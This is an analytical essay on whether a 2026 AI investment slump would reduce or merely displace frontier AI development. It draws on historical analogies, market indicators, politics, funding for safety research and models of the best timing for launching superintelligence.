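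Suppose a developer with 100 units of compute would have reached 220 after a year, but reaches only 120, so it gives up 100. Its rivals start with 400 units between them and end the year with 920. How much of the abandoned work did they take over? That depends on how fast they would have grown anyway:

| Rivals' expected growth | Rivals' expected compute | Rivals' actual compute | Displacement rate |
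|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold | 920 | 920 | 0 |
| 2.2-fold | 880 | 920 | 0.4 |
| 2.1-fold | 840 | 920 | 0.8 |

Changing the forecast by less than 10% changes the estimate from no displacement to almost complete displacement. Forecasts of compute growth are rarely that accurate, and the estimate is even more sensitive to errors when the developer that cuts back is small compared with its rivals.

For the same reason, a fall at one company does not by itself show that development has been reduced. Microsoft is renting from fewer small cloud companies while building more data centres of its own, according to a CNBC report cited by the blogger Waters (2026) in *The Pump Before the Dump*. Anyone who looked only at the small cloud companies would think demand had disappeared. Growth at a rival does not by itself show displacement either. Microsoft trained a large model after hiring most of Inflection's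 staff, but it might have trained one without them.

### What a sound test needs

A cut in investment is a better test of displacement if its cause has nothing to do with AI progress, such as a rise in interest rates or a general recession. If investors leave because the technology has stalled, rivals will lose interest too and won't take up the abandoned work. Displacement would then look low, even though rivals might have taken over much more of the work if funding had fallen for another reason.

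Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, add that the change should be a surprise, because people who expect it will act early. It should also have a clear date and affect a well-defined group.

A test also needs a comparison group that was similar before the change, wasn't affected by it, and would otherwise have developed in much the same way. The shrinking developer's rivals make a poor comparison group because they may take over its work. If 20 units of work move from the developer to its rivals, the difference between them shifts by 40 units even though the total amount of work hasn't changed.

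Finally, the measure has to cover every developer, including those that publish nothing, because otherwise it would count work that moves out of public view as work that has stopped.

Few real events meet all these conditions. The four cases below meet some of them, and each resembles a different way AI development might move.

### Polluting plants with new owners

American companies under pressure over pollution often sell their polluting plants. Duchin, Gao and Xu (2022), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, studied 888 such sales between 2000 and 2020, using the toxic releases that factories must report to the US Environmental Protection Agency. They found no significant difference between the change in releases at these plants and the change at plants that kept their owners, whether they measured total releases, releases relative to output, or releases weighted by toxicity. Pollution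 also did not fall at the buyers' and sellers' other plants.

The buyers faced less scrutiny. They were 7.9 percentage points more likely than the sellers to be private companies, and 5.1 points less likely to have a public environmental and social rating. Many already supplied the seller, bought from it or ran a joint venture with it, so the seller could keep using what the plant made. After the sales, the sellers' ratings improved and they became about 6 percentage points less likely to face EPA action. Duchin and colleagues also find, in the final version of the study (*Journal of Finance*, 2025), that pollution did not decline.

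A frontier developer could hand a risky project to a less well-known partner and license the result. Its record would improve, but the same models would still exist.

But the study can't show how much abandoned AI work others would take over, because it includes only plants that were sold, not plants that closed. It is more useful on hazard per unit. Plants polluted about as much under less scrutinised owners as before, which is some evidence against assuming that a less visible developer is always more dangerous. However, the old and new owners had to report their releases under the same law, whereas many of the duties on large AI developers don't apply to small ones.

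### The American limits on stem-cell research

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to the cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use private or state money for new lines. The decision surprised many of them, which makes it a fairly good test of whether limiting funding reduces research or displaces it.

To trace later research, Furman and colleagues counted how often researchers in America and elsewhere cited 16 core articles on human embryonic stem cells. They compared these counts with those for 51 core articles on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. American researchers had pioneered both fields in 1998, but the new policy affected only the stem-cell work. Other stem-cell research would have made a worse comparison, because scientists who lost their funding could easily switch to it.

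American stem-cell research fell much further behind foreign research than American work on RNA interference did. If the American share of both fields had shrunk equally, the cause would probably have been the growth of science abroad. Relative to foreign research, and allowing for the trend in RNA interference, American stem-cell research was 59% lower in 2002 and 2003 and 29% lower from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was no longer significant.

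Output fell by an average of 33% at the 25 leading American universities and 46% at other American institutions. The leading universities recovered first, and almost fully by the end of the period. Harvard's stem-cell institute had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. American scientists also worked with colleagues abroad, and the number of articles they wrote together fell only in 2001. Very little state money had arrived by the time the recovery began.

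These results are weaker evidence of displacement between countries than they seem, because they measure American research relative to foreign research. Suppose each side starts with 100 articles. If American output falls to 41 and foreign output stays at 100, American output has fallen 59% relative to foreign output, the total has fallen from 200 to 141, and the displacement rate is 0. If American output instead falls to 58 and foreign output rises to 142, the relative fall is the same, but the total is still 200 and the displacement rate is 1.

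Furman and colleagues also report no significant change in worldwide stem-cell research relative to research on RNA interference, but in their equation that figure seems to describe researchers outside the United States. If so, foreign scientists didn't take over enough of the work for the test to detect it. The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* presents the opposite view, that the policy increased funding worldwide by mobilising state governments, companies and donors.

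If one group of investors abandoned AI, the best-known developers might similarly find other backers within a few years while weaker ones did not. But AI developers would have far more money to replace. The federal government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cell research in 2005, which a few rich donors could cover. They could not cover what OpenAI is trying to raise, which is roughly a thousand times as much. Stem-cell scientists also publish their work, so counting citations covers nearly everyone in the field, whereas a similar count for AI would miss most of what frontier developers do.

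### Emissions that move abroad

When one country makes its companies pay for carbon emissions, some production may move to countries that don't. Economists call this carbon leakage. The leakage rate is the increase in emissions elsewhere divided by the cut at home, so it is a displacement rate.

*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews studies of schemes in which companies buy and sell permits to emit. In 25 modelling studies, the leakage rate averaged 27% but ranged from −8% to 90%. The rate was almost 5 percentage points lower for every additional 10% of world emissions that a scheme covered. In a model by Paroussos and colleagues cited there, leakage through lost competitiveness falls from 28% to 3% if China joins the European Union's effort.

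Observed data show a different pattern. Chen and colleagues pooled three studies of international trade and found no significant leakage. But four studies of investment found that companies shifted more of their new investment outside the emissions trading schemes, even in China's pilot schemes, where permits cost only about $5 a tonne on average. The investment studies can't be combined into a single leakage rate, partly because some of them count new subsidiaries instead of emissions.

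The effect on trade is weak partly because the European Union gave its most exposed industries many free permits, so these companies had little reason to move, and partly because many studies look only at particular industries or countries. World Commerce Review's *The EU must stop carbon leakage at the border* describes a broader analysis, which finds that the scheme cut the EU's emissions by about 2 to 2.5 percentage points a year, but that high-emission activities increased outside the EU.

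Carbon leakage is a good comparison for a general slump. An investor retreat that reaches most of the world's developers is like a carbon scheme with wide coverage, so it would probably cause less displacement than a single company losing its backers. The investment results also suggest that existing data centres will mostly stay where they are, and that displacement would show up first in who builds the next ones. In some of the models, thresholds shift work to more polluting companies that are too small for the rules to cover. The same could happen under AI laws that apply only above a certain revenue.

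Leakage can be negative. Companies covered by the schemes in Tokyo and nearby Saitama also cut emissions at sites the rules didn't cover, apparently because they applied what they had learned. The AI equivalent would be an American slowdown that also slowed Chinese developers who train on American models' answers.

The comparison with carbon pricing fails in two ways. A carbon price leaves foreign companies with as much money as before, whereas a slump in AI investment may not. A tonne of carbon dioxide also does the same damage wherever it comes from, so economists can add up the tonnes, but they can't add up AI development in the same way.

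### A weapons programme that nobody saw

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed a treaty banning such weapons. At about the same time, the Soviet government began a new programme that used genetic engineering to make germs more suitable for war, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). The Soviet biological weapons programme employed between 25,000 and 32,000 people at its peak, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons*.

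Much of the work took place under civilian cover. Outsiders didn't learn its full scale until scientists defected in 1989 and 1992, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. The number of sites is still uncertain. That article counts nearly 50 institutes and factories plus five military ones, whereas the Federation of American Scientists puts the total at 20 to 30. For about 17 years, anyone counting only known programmes would have concluded that the two superpowers had given up biological weapons.

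This was certainly hidden development, but it may not have been displacement. It was displacement only if the Soviet programme grew because the American one ended. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and Zilinskas gives other reasons for the programme's expansion. One was that Soviet biology had fallen behind, and biologists who wanted to introduce genetic engineering used its military value to win support.

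Soviet officials also seem to have believed that the Americans had never stopped their germ weapons program. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) describes a history by Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg, who think that this false belief led the Soviet Union to make more anthrax weapons. If an AI developer slows down and its rivals don't believe it, they may similarly speed up to beat it, so it matters that each side can see what the other is doing.

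An AI programme would be harder to hide than a biological weapons programme. A factory for biological weapons can pass for a vaccine factory, but a frontier AI developer needs a very large supply of electricity and tens of thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies make. But satellite pictures of a data centre don't show whether its chips are being used to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions.

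### What to look for in AI

Several indicators together might distinguish reduced development from displaced development, but no single one does. The table lists what each indicator would probably show over a year or two if a large developer cut back.

| Indicator | Reduction | Visible displacement | Hidden displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip output and shipments | Fall below earlier forecasts | Hold up, with known rivals buying more | Hold up, but known buyers account for fewer of the chips |
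| Rental prices for chips | Fall, and more chips stand idle | Fall, then steady as rivals rent the chips | Fall, then steady, but nobody knows who rents the chips |
| Total use of chips | Falls | Stays steady | Stays steady, but seems to fall if one counts only known users |
| Data-centre power | Grows more slowly | Grows at rivals' sites | Grows at sites with no known AI customer |
| Known training runs | Fewer or smaller | Fewer at one developer, more at rivals | Fewer or smaller |
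| Staff moves | Researchers leave the field | Researchers join rivals | Researchers join employers that publish little |
| Pace of the best models | Slows | Slows little | Slows in public, perhaps with a sudden jump later |
| Lag of open and Chinese models | Depends on whether their makers are short of money too | Shrinks if their makers take over the work | Seems longer than it is |

A fall in the number of known training runs could mean that development has shrunk or that it has moved to secret programmes, and a slower pace of published models is nearly as ambiguous. Chips and electricity are the most useful things to track because even secret programmes need them.

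Other indicators are easy to misread. The lag of Chinese models, for example, can shrink without any work moving to China. Chip rents can fall for three reasons. If one developer gives up 10 chips out of 100 and others rent 8 of them, rents fall and use drops by only 2, which is mostly displacement. If nobody else wants the 10 chips, rents fall and use drops by 10, which is reduced development. But if manufacturers deliver 20 new chips and customers rent 15 of them, rents fall while use rises, and no developer has given anything up.

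### What the indicators show so far

Rental prices for AI chips rose for most of 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports in *The Great GPU Shortage* that the hourly price of a one-year Nvidia H100 rental rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Rent for the newer B200 rose 120% between January and late October, according to figures from the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reported by Asianet Newsable.

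Then the market weakened. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of chips. A summary by the Taiwanese news site NOWnews gives the details. An unnamed executive said that multi-year rental prices for some of the most advanced chips had dropped by 30 to 40% in a few weeks. Eugene Cheah, who runs the AI company Featherless AI, had signed leases at up to 20% below the October average. At an event for trading chip contracts, 59% of attendees wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. Some of the sellers were AI companies that no longer wanted computing they had already agreed to rent.

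The price data show a smaller fall. The hourly rent for a B200 dropped 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, then rose again in the last week of the month. If rents had held steady from late October to 8 November, they would still have been about twice the January level after this fall.

Customers paid for 79% more tokens in November than in October, but the average price of a token fell 39%, so spending rose only 8%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Spending had grown 40% the month before.

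New supply explains falling chip rents and rising use at least as well as displacement does. Large technology companies had doubled their capital expenditure in a year, and many of the chips they bought were coming into use. The AI companies that wanted to sell their contracts had probably given up some computing capacity, but nobody has published how much, who took it, or whether the new users train models.

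The number of tokens is also a poor measure of how many chips are in use. If customers switched to smaller models, the extra 79% might have needed few additional chips. It doesn't measure development either, because customers' tokens come from finished models. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, points out that people treat both token prices and chip rents as measures of demand for AI, yet the two moved in opposite directions in 2026.

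The other indicators have changed little since the sell-off began, or changed for reasons unrelated to money:

| Indicator | Latest reading | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Chip output and shipments | Nvidia raised its revenue forecast for 2027 in November, and buyers have reserved nearly all AI memory chips through 2028 | Revenue doesn't show where the chips end up |
| Data-centre power | Goldman Sachs expects about 60% of the American capacity planned for 2027 to open on time | Power use doesn't reveal what the chips are doing |
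| Known training runs | Anthropic moved the start of its next run from November to January | Developers don't have to announce their runs |
| Staff moves | Senior researchers left OpenAI, but before the sell-off | New employers may keep their projects secret |
| Pace of the best models | Too early to judge, since developers paid for this autumn's models before the sell-off | Developers may keep their best models for internal use |
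| Lag of open models | 4 to 7 months in tests and estimates published between July and October | Tests of ability may miss what a determined user can get from a model |
| Lag of Chinese models | None among the ten most advanced in late November | Developers may hold back their best models |

Waters reports that Nvidia has lowered its financial commitments to small cloud companies from $36 billion to $32 billion. This is an early sign of reduction, because those companies may now buy fewer chips. But larger companies could buy the chips instead, so the cut might change only who owns them.

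### Chips that the figures miss

Published chip rents cover only part of the market. Most computing is sold under private long-term contracts. Because quotes are so scattered, SemiAnalysis's *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* combines prices from large and small cloud companies, online marketplaces and brokers with surveys of contracts. Chips that Google or Meta bought for their own use never reach the rental market, so either company could move thousands of them from serving customers to training a model without affecting rents.

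Smuggled chips are even harder to count. Waters cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules keep out of China, had turned up in a data centre in Shanghai. One discovery doesn't show how many chips are being smuggled, but black-market prices give some indication. If large numbers of chips were flowing to China because of a glut in America, Chinese buyers would pay less for them. But the price of restricted Nvidia chips on the Chinese black market had more than doubled by 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026*. That rise and the eightfold mark-up on one Nvidia server this autumn make large-scale leakage to China unlikely so far, though black-market prices don't show how many chips Chinese developers rent in other countries.

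Government programmes could avoid these markets by secretly ordering chips directly from the manufacturer. The best check would be to compare the number of chips made with the number in known data centres. Spare parts, chips in transit and errors would also contribute to the gap, so only a large or growing gap would suggest a secret programme.

### Why autumn 2026 is hard to interpret

AI shares began to fall in October, but OpenAI had already paused some training in August over safety. Anthropic delayed its next model for the same reason, shortly after it had raised more money than any company before it. If the number of large training runs falls this winter, some of that drop would have happened even without the slump in shares.

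On the Thursday after the Democrats won the midterm elections, the Nasdaq fell 5.5% and Nvidia's shares fell 9.3%, according to NDTV. Investors feared closer scrutiny of data centres. In June the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill to pause construction of new ones until safety laws were in place. The bill has not passed, and the investor Ritesh Malik told NDTV that sweeping new laws were unlikely before 2029.

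The election may not provide a sound test, because it may affect development in ways unrelated to share prices. It does have an exact date, and technical progress had little to do with the day's losses. But a company that cancels a data centre in 2027 may have run out of money, or it may have expected local officials to refuse a permit. The draft American rules against renting chips to Chinese developers abroad could also stop some work from moving to China, which would make displacement look low.

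The three causes affect companies differently, which offers a way to tell them apart. A shortage of money should hurt companies with large debts wherever they build. Political opposition should delay American data centres, including those of companies that can easily pay for them. The safety delays have so far come mainly from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both have large cash reserves. If indebted companies cut back in Asia and Europe while Google and Microsoft kept building there, a shortage of money would be the most likely explanation. But Google and Microsoft might be taking over the abandoned work, in which case the gap between the two groups would overstate the total reduction.

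Forecasts from before October, such as the 25% growth in capital expenditure that UBS expected for 2027, provide another baseline. If total spending, including that of Chinese and privately owned companies, grows much more slowly than forecast, some development has probably been lost. If it grows as forecast but different companies do the spending, displacement is more likely. The accounts due early next year will mostly reflect orders placed before the sell-off.

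## What would a slump do to regulation and to money for safety work?

American politics turned against the AI industry during 2026, but most of that change came before AI shares began to fall in October, so the slump can't have caused it. A longer slump could help campaigners win binding limits on AI, or it could persuade legislators that the warnings about powerful AI were exaggerated. It would probably reduce the money for safety research outside the companies, because many of the donors hold AI shares.

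### Ellen's case for preparing

Remmelt Ellen argues in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* that for a short time after a crash, campaigners could win limits that AI companies would normally block. The companies would be short of money, and executives busy keeping them alive would have less time to fight new restrictions. Journalists who used to admire the companies would turn hostile, and the public would grow angry about the wasted money and the harm done by AI products. Ellen thinks campaigners would miss the chance unless a broad coalition had prepared for it.

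He would rather rely on a crash than on a "warning shot", a frightening accident that shows how dangerous AI has become. By the time such an accident happens, AI systems can already do great damage, and the companies might still find backers for models they described as safer.

One of Ellen's unconvinced readers argued that other companies would buy the failed ones, people would keep using their products, and only investors would be angry. Ellen replied that artists, privacy campaigners, environmentalists and families targeted by deepfakes were already angry, and that the failure of one leading company would frighten investors away from the rest. The reader then put the chance of a cascading crash at 25%. Another reader pointed out that Google has enormous profits and that other developers have rich patrons. This second objection is more serious, because an industry whose largest companies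 stay rich can still pay for lobbying.

### Leicht's case for worrying

In *Bubble Politics*, the policy writer Anton Leicht thinks a crash would reduce the influence of people who warn about AI. They gained that influence by correctly predicting that AI would progress faster than most people expected. If share prices collapse, legislators may decide that these people exaggerated, even if the technology is still improving. Laws against catastrophic risks would lose support, because the case for them depends on AI becoming very powerful. Policies that promote AI would also lose support, and populist politicians who want to punish the technology industry would gain.

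Leicht thinks AI shares could crash even if the technology doesn't disappoint, because investors have bet on futures that can't all happen. Some have backed a few countries that hope to host computing for the whole world, while others have backed projects to give every country its own data centres. One group will lose money even if AI thrives. He also thinks developers have already secured most of the computing they need for the next few years, so a crash could leave the world with equally dangerous AI and less preparation for it.

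Ellen agrees with part of this. He expects people to ridicule talk of powerful AI after a crash, so he has suggested campaigning for limits on computing power, rules against collecting data without permission, protection for workers and stricter product liability. The two writers disagree about whether a popular revolt against AI would produce useful laws. A limit on computing power would slow every developer in the country, whatever voters' reasons for supporting it, but rules on copyright or layoffs might hardly affect the most dangerous work.

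Leicht advises people who have made bold predictions to keep quiet for a while after a crash. He allows that a small crash could even help by separating the debate about AI risk from the success of particular products. He says some of the greatest risks come from models that companies use only internally.

### Rescues and subsidies

A government might also decide that AI companies are too important to fail. During the boom, OpenAI's finance chief called for a federal "backstop" for data-centre debt, and the company asked the White House for tax credits and loans, according to The People United's campaign page *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*. The finance chief withdrew the backstop remark soon after making it in November 2025, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company did not want government guarantees.

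The American government has since become a shareholder in many companies, committing about $10 billion in total, mostly for 10% of the chip maker Intel (CBS News, *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*). Stakes in AI developers were under discussion well before the sell-off. A June headline read *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026). In July Altman reportedly discussed offering the government 5% of OpenAI (Mint, *Maybe I should do it*). In October Trump said he might consider deals with OpenAI and Anthropic but ruled out nationalising the leading developers (Sen, *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia*). In late November he said it was "probably not too late" for a stake in Nvidia.

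None of these stakes would be large enough to rescue a failing developer. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, so the $10 billion the government has committed to all its holdings would last the company less than three months.

The government can help AI companies by loosening rules, which costs it less than giving them cash. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, call this a covert bailout, a term that also covers tax relief and protection from competition. Their main example is the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which passed the Senate in November and would make data centres easier to build. They also cite a White House request on 12 November that agencies limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. But the Securities and Exchange Commission had already signalled in the summer that it would relax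 its rules for some data-centre debt, so not all of this help is a response to falling share prices.

Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer oppose the permitting bill, and "bailout" is a strong word for a law that would also help healthy companies. The bill could still offset part of a slump. If permits are limiting construction more than money is, faster permitting would let companies build more even as their funding fell. The administration also plans to name more than two dozen AI "national champions" and help them sell abroad, according to *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’* (Stan, 2026).

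Politicians and commentators in both parties object to spending public money on AI-related bailouts. Common Dreams' *We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself* describes an October draft House resolution, led by the Democrats Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, that opposes extra funds or exceptional regulatory support for companies that fail because of AI. Charles (2026) reports in *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* that Schiff, a Democratic senator, urged Congress in November to refuse bailouts. On the right, Horowitz, in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, compares the situation with the bank rescues of 2008. He fears that officials will use competition with China to justify treating every financing problem as a national emergency.

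A government rescue would undo some of the reduction in development that a slump might cause, although the government could insist on audits or safety rules in return. A rescue could also make the government reluctant to regulate. If the government owned 5% of OpenAI at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, its stake would be worth $62.5 billion, and a safety law that cut the company's value by a fifth would cost the government $12.5 billion.

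### The elections and the sell-off

The elections of 3 November gave the Democrats at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests.

Voters turned on the AI industry before AI shares fell, not afterwards as Ellen had predicted. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports that 65% of 1,000 Americans surveyed in August opposed building data centres in their communities. AI shares were still rising towards their peak then. The public had also seen something like a warning shot before the slump, when Hugging Face was attacked in July.

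The companies' lobbying failed even though it was well funded. Leading the Future, a political network backed by technology investors and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million of support in August 2025. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, writes that such groups struggled to turn their spending into victories.

Politics also affected share prices, as in the plunge two days after the election, although the market had risen sharply the day before. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Trump says voters should blame themselves for stock market rout* that Trump told voters they had caused their own losses. In a longer slump, the companies could use the same argument against new laws, since millions of Americans hold AI shares through their pension accounts. Ellen's account leaves out this advantage for the industry.

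How much voters cared about AI is also disputed. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports another poll in which only 1% named AI as what drove their vote. Both results can be right, because an issue can matter to many voters without being the most important one for most of them.

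People can oppose data centres without being concerned about catastrophe. Among opponents in the August survey, 28% mentioned the environment as a reason, 15% their quality of life and 10% electricity or water bills, while 13% mentioned distrust of AI or the industry. A company could address many of these complaints by using less water, making less noise and paying for its own power, and still train the same models.

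Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act would go further, stopping construction nationwide even by companies with plenty of money. She introduced it four months before the sell-off, and it was still in committee, according to NDTV. Bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

They would also need to overcome a veto. Trump has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation. Overriding him takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Even with every Democrat, a bill would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A more modest law on catastrophic risk has better prospects. The Republican senator Ted Cruz has said he hopes the parties can find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes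 select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

So far, Leicht's fear that a crash would discredit concerns about AI safety has not come true. In November more than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new caucus on AI safety. Lau and colleagues also report that the Democrat Lori Trahan was rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Legislators would be unlikely to do this work if they thought AI had been a fad.

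But the sell-off is a weak test of Leicht's argument. He was worried about a crash that looked like proof that AI had failed, and a few bad weeks for technology shares have not looked like that. AI models were still improving quickly, and investors sold partly because they expected regulation. The clearest political response to the slump itself is the campaign against bailouts, which is more about public money than safety.

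### Who pays for safety research

Nobody publishes a full count of spending on AI safety research, but the developers almost certainly pay for most of it. Anthropic reported that 6% of its research computing went to safety in one week. At that share, a developer that spent $10 billion on research computing would spend $600 million of it on safety. Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the field, invited proposals for technical safety research in February 2025 and expected to give about $40million over five months, so a developer short of cash could cut more safety research than charities could replace.

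Charitable money matters more than its size suggests, because it pays for researchers who don't work for the companies they study. Yet much of it comes from fortunes made in technology:

| Donor | Connection to AI shares |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | Its main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early investor in Anthropic, and his wife Cari Tuna |
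| Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype | Invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic |
| Anthropic's co-founders | Have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity, though not only to AI safety |
| OpenAI Foundation | Owned about 26% of OpenAI in October 2025, when it promised $25 billion for health and for making society resilient to AI |

Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, 60% of it in AI shares, and gives away 5% a year. If AI shares halve in value and its other investments fall by a fifth, it has $6.2 billion left, and its annual giving drops from $500 million to $310 million. A foundation can reduce its giving by less if it spends a larger share of its capital, but it can't do so indefinitely.

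Slower AI development would give researchers more time, which would make up for some of the lost money. If dangerous systems were three years away, the foundation would give $1.5 billion before they arrived if there were no slump. At the lower rate, it would need almost five years to give as much, so the slump would have to delay those systems by about 22 months to make up for the lost money fully. A two-year slowdown in chip purchases is expected to delay them by only five months to a year.

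This autumn the largest donors may have become richer, because Anthropic's shares recovered from an early fall and were well above the offer price by early December. Such swings make it hard for donors to promise several years of support. Support can also end abruptly. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed in November 2022, staff at its charitable fund, which had backed AI safety projects, resigned within days and warned that they might not be able to pay grants they had already promised.

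Some people want safety donors to sell their AI shares, because owning them gives donors a reason to oppose strict limits on AI companies. The donors can reply that the shares are worth most when AI is advancing fastest and safety work is most urgent. That reply is weaker if high interest rates cause the slump, because the donors could lose half their money while dangerous AI was almost as close as before.

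Government money depends less directly on share prices. Britain committed £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became AISI, and in 2025 AISI started a £15 million programme of alignment research with companies, charities and other governments. Ministers can protect programmes this small even when tax revenue falls. They could also easily cut the programmes if a crash convinced them that powerful AI was far away, as Leicht expects, or increase the funding after another attack like the one on Hugging Face.

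### Hiring the researchers who lose their jobs

Developers can pay AI researchers far more than charities and governments can. If developers laid off people who had worked on making models more capable in a slump, some might accept a lower salary to work on safety. They would bring experience of training large models that few outside researchers have.

Safety organisations would still need money to hire them. Suppose a researcher costs $500,000 a year, including computing. The foundation's $500 million would pay for 1,000 researchers, but after the slump its $310 million would pay for only 620. It could keep all 1,000 only if the cost of each fell by 38%, to $310,000. A government agency whose budget had not been cut would gain more from lower costs, because it could hire more people with the same money.

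No frontier developer has yet laid off many researchers for lack of money, so there is no direct evidence of where they would go. Larger companies would probably hire the best of them, as they did when start-ups stopped competing in 2024. Safety organisations would have a better chance of hiring those who already wanted to change direction. A few of the others might use cheap chips to invent designs that need far less computing power, as Ellen fears.

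## Would less or later AI development be better overall?

A slump in AI investment could lower catastrophic risk and still leave the world worse off, because people would wait longer for AI's benefits. Suppose advanced AI could end most deaths. If only people alive today count, delaying it by a year is worthwhile only if the delay cuts the chance of human extinction by about 0.75 percentage points. A far smaller cut is enough if future generations count too. A financial crash would also destroy jobs and savings, whatever its effect on AI.

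### Yearly and one-time risk

Some risks build up year after year. A pandemic, a nuclear war, or a disaster in which someone misuses an existing AI model could happen in any year. Other risks come only once, when a dangerous capability first arrives. If people build an AI much smarter than themselves and keep control of it, most of that danger has passed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the first kind state risks and the second kind step risks, which some writers now call "transition risks."

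A delay means more years of exposure to risks such as pandemics and wars before advanced AI arrives. This counts against delay only if advanced AI would reduce those risks, for instance by helping to develop vaccines much faster.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, compares the risk from deploying advanced AI with the risk of other catastrophes while we wait. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarises the result as a rule that we should stop waiting once the yearly percentage increase in AI's chance of arriving safely falls to the yearly risk of other catastrophes. Suppose advanced AI has a 90% chance of arriving safely, and other catastrophes have a 0.1% chance of happening each year until it does. Another year of waiting must then raise the 90% by at least 0.09 percentage points to be worthwhile. Binder was surprised by how easily an AI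 risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity.

Waiting reduces the one-time risk only if people use the extra time to make AI safer. Suppose dangerous AI is three years away, the risk would be 20% if it arrived today, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The risk on arrival is then 14.6%. With one more year of research at the same pace, it would be 13.1%. But if a slump caused that one-year delay and also slowed safety research by 38%, the risk on arrival would be 15.4%, higher than with no slump.

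### What a year's delay costs people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom, or about 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If advanced AI would end most of these deaths, each year of delay would mean about 62 million more deaths. A one-year delay would therefore save lives overall only if it cut the probability of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points. A cut of one point would save about 83 million lives on average, and a cut of half a point about 41 million.

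At that rate, a two-year slowdown, which might cause a delay of five months to a year, would have to cut the risk by 0.3 to 0.75 points to be worthwhile. Whether it could do so depends mainly on how large the risk is. If researchers remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a year's delay cuts a 50% risk by five points but a 5% risk by only half a point, and it breaks even at a risk of 7.5%. A year's delay is therefore easily worthwhile if the risk is about 50%, as Geoffrey Irving estimates. If the risk is 5 to 10%, as AI researchers typically estimate in surveys, the delay may or may not be worthwhile.

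Bostrom works out a fuller version in years of life. He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to risky heart surgery on a patient who will die without it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch it now or never, launching lengthens the average life as long as

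(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

The more useful part of the paper allows people to wait while safety improves. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, *m*₁ the rate afterwards, and *k* the rate at which research reduces the risk. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

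(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *k*)

Some of the resulting waits are:

| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait for superintelligence is short when research is very slow, because waiting gains little, and when research is very fast, because the risk soon falls. It is longest when research moves at a moderate pace. Caring less about the distant future makes the best wait longer, because the extra centuries of life that superintelligence could bring then count for less. If life after superintelligence would be twice as good as life now, most of the best waits become shorter.

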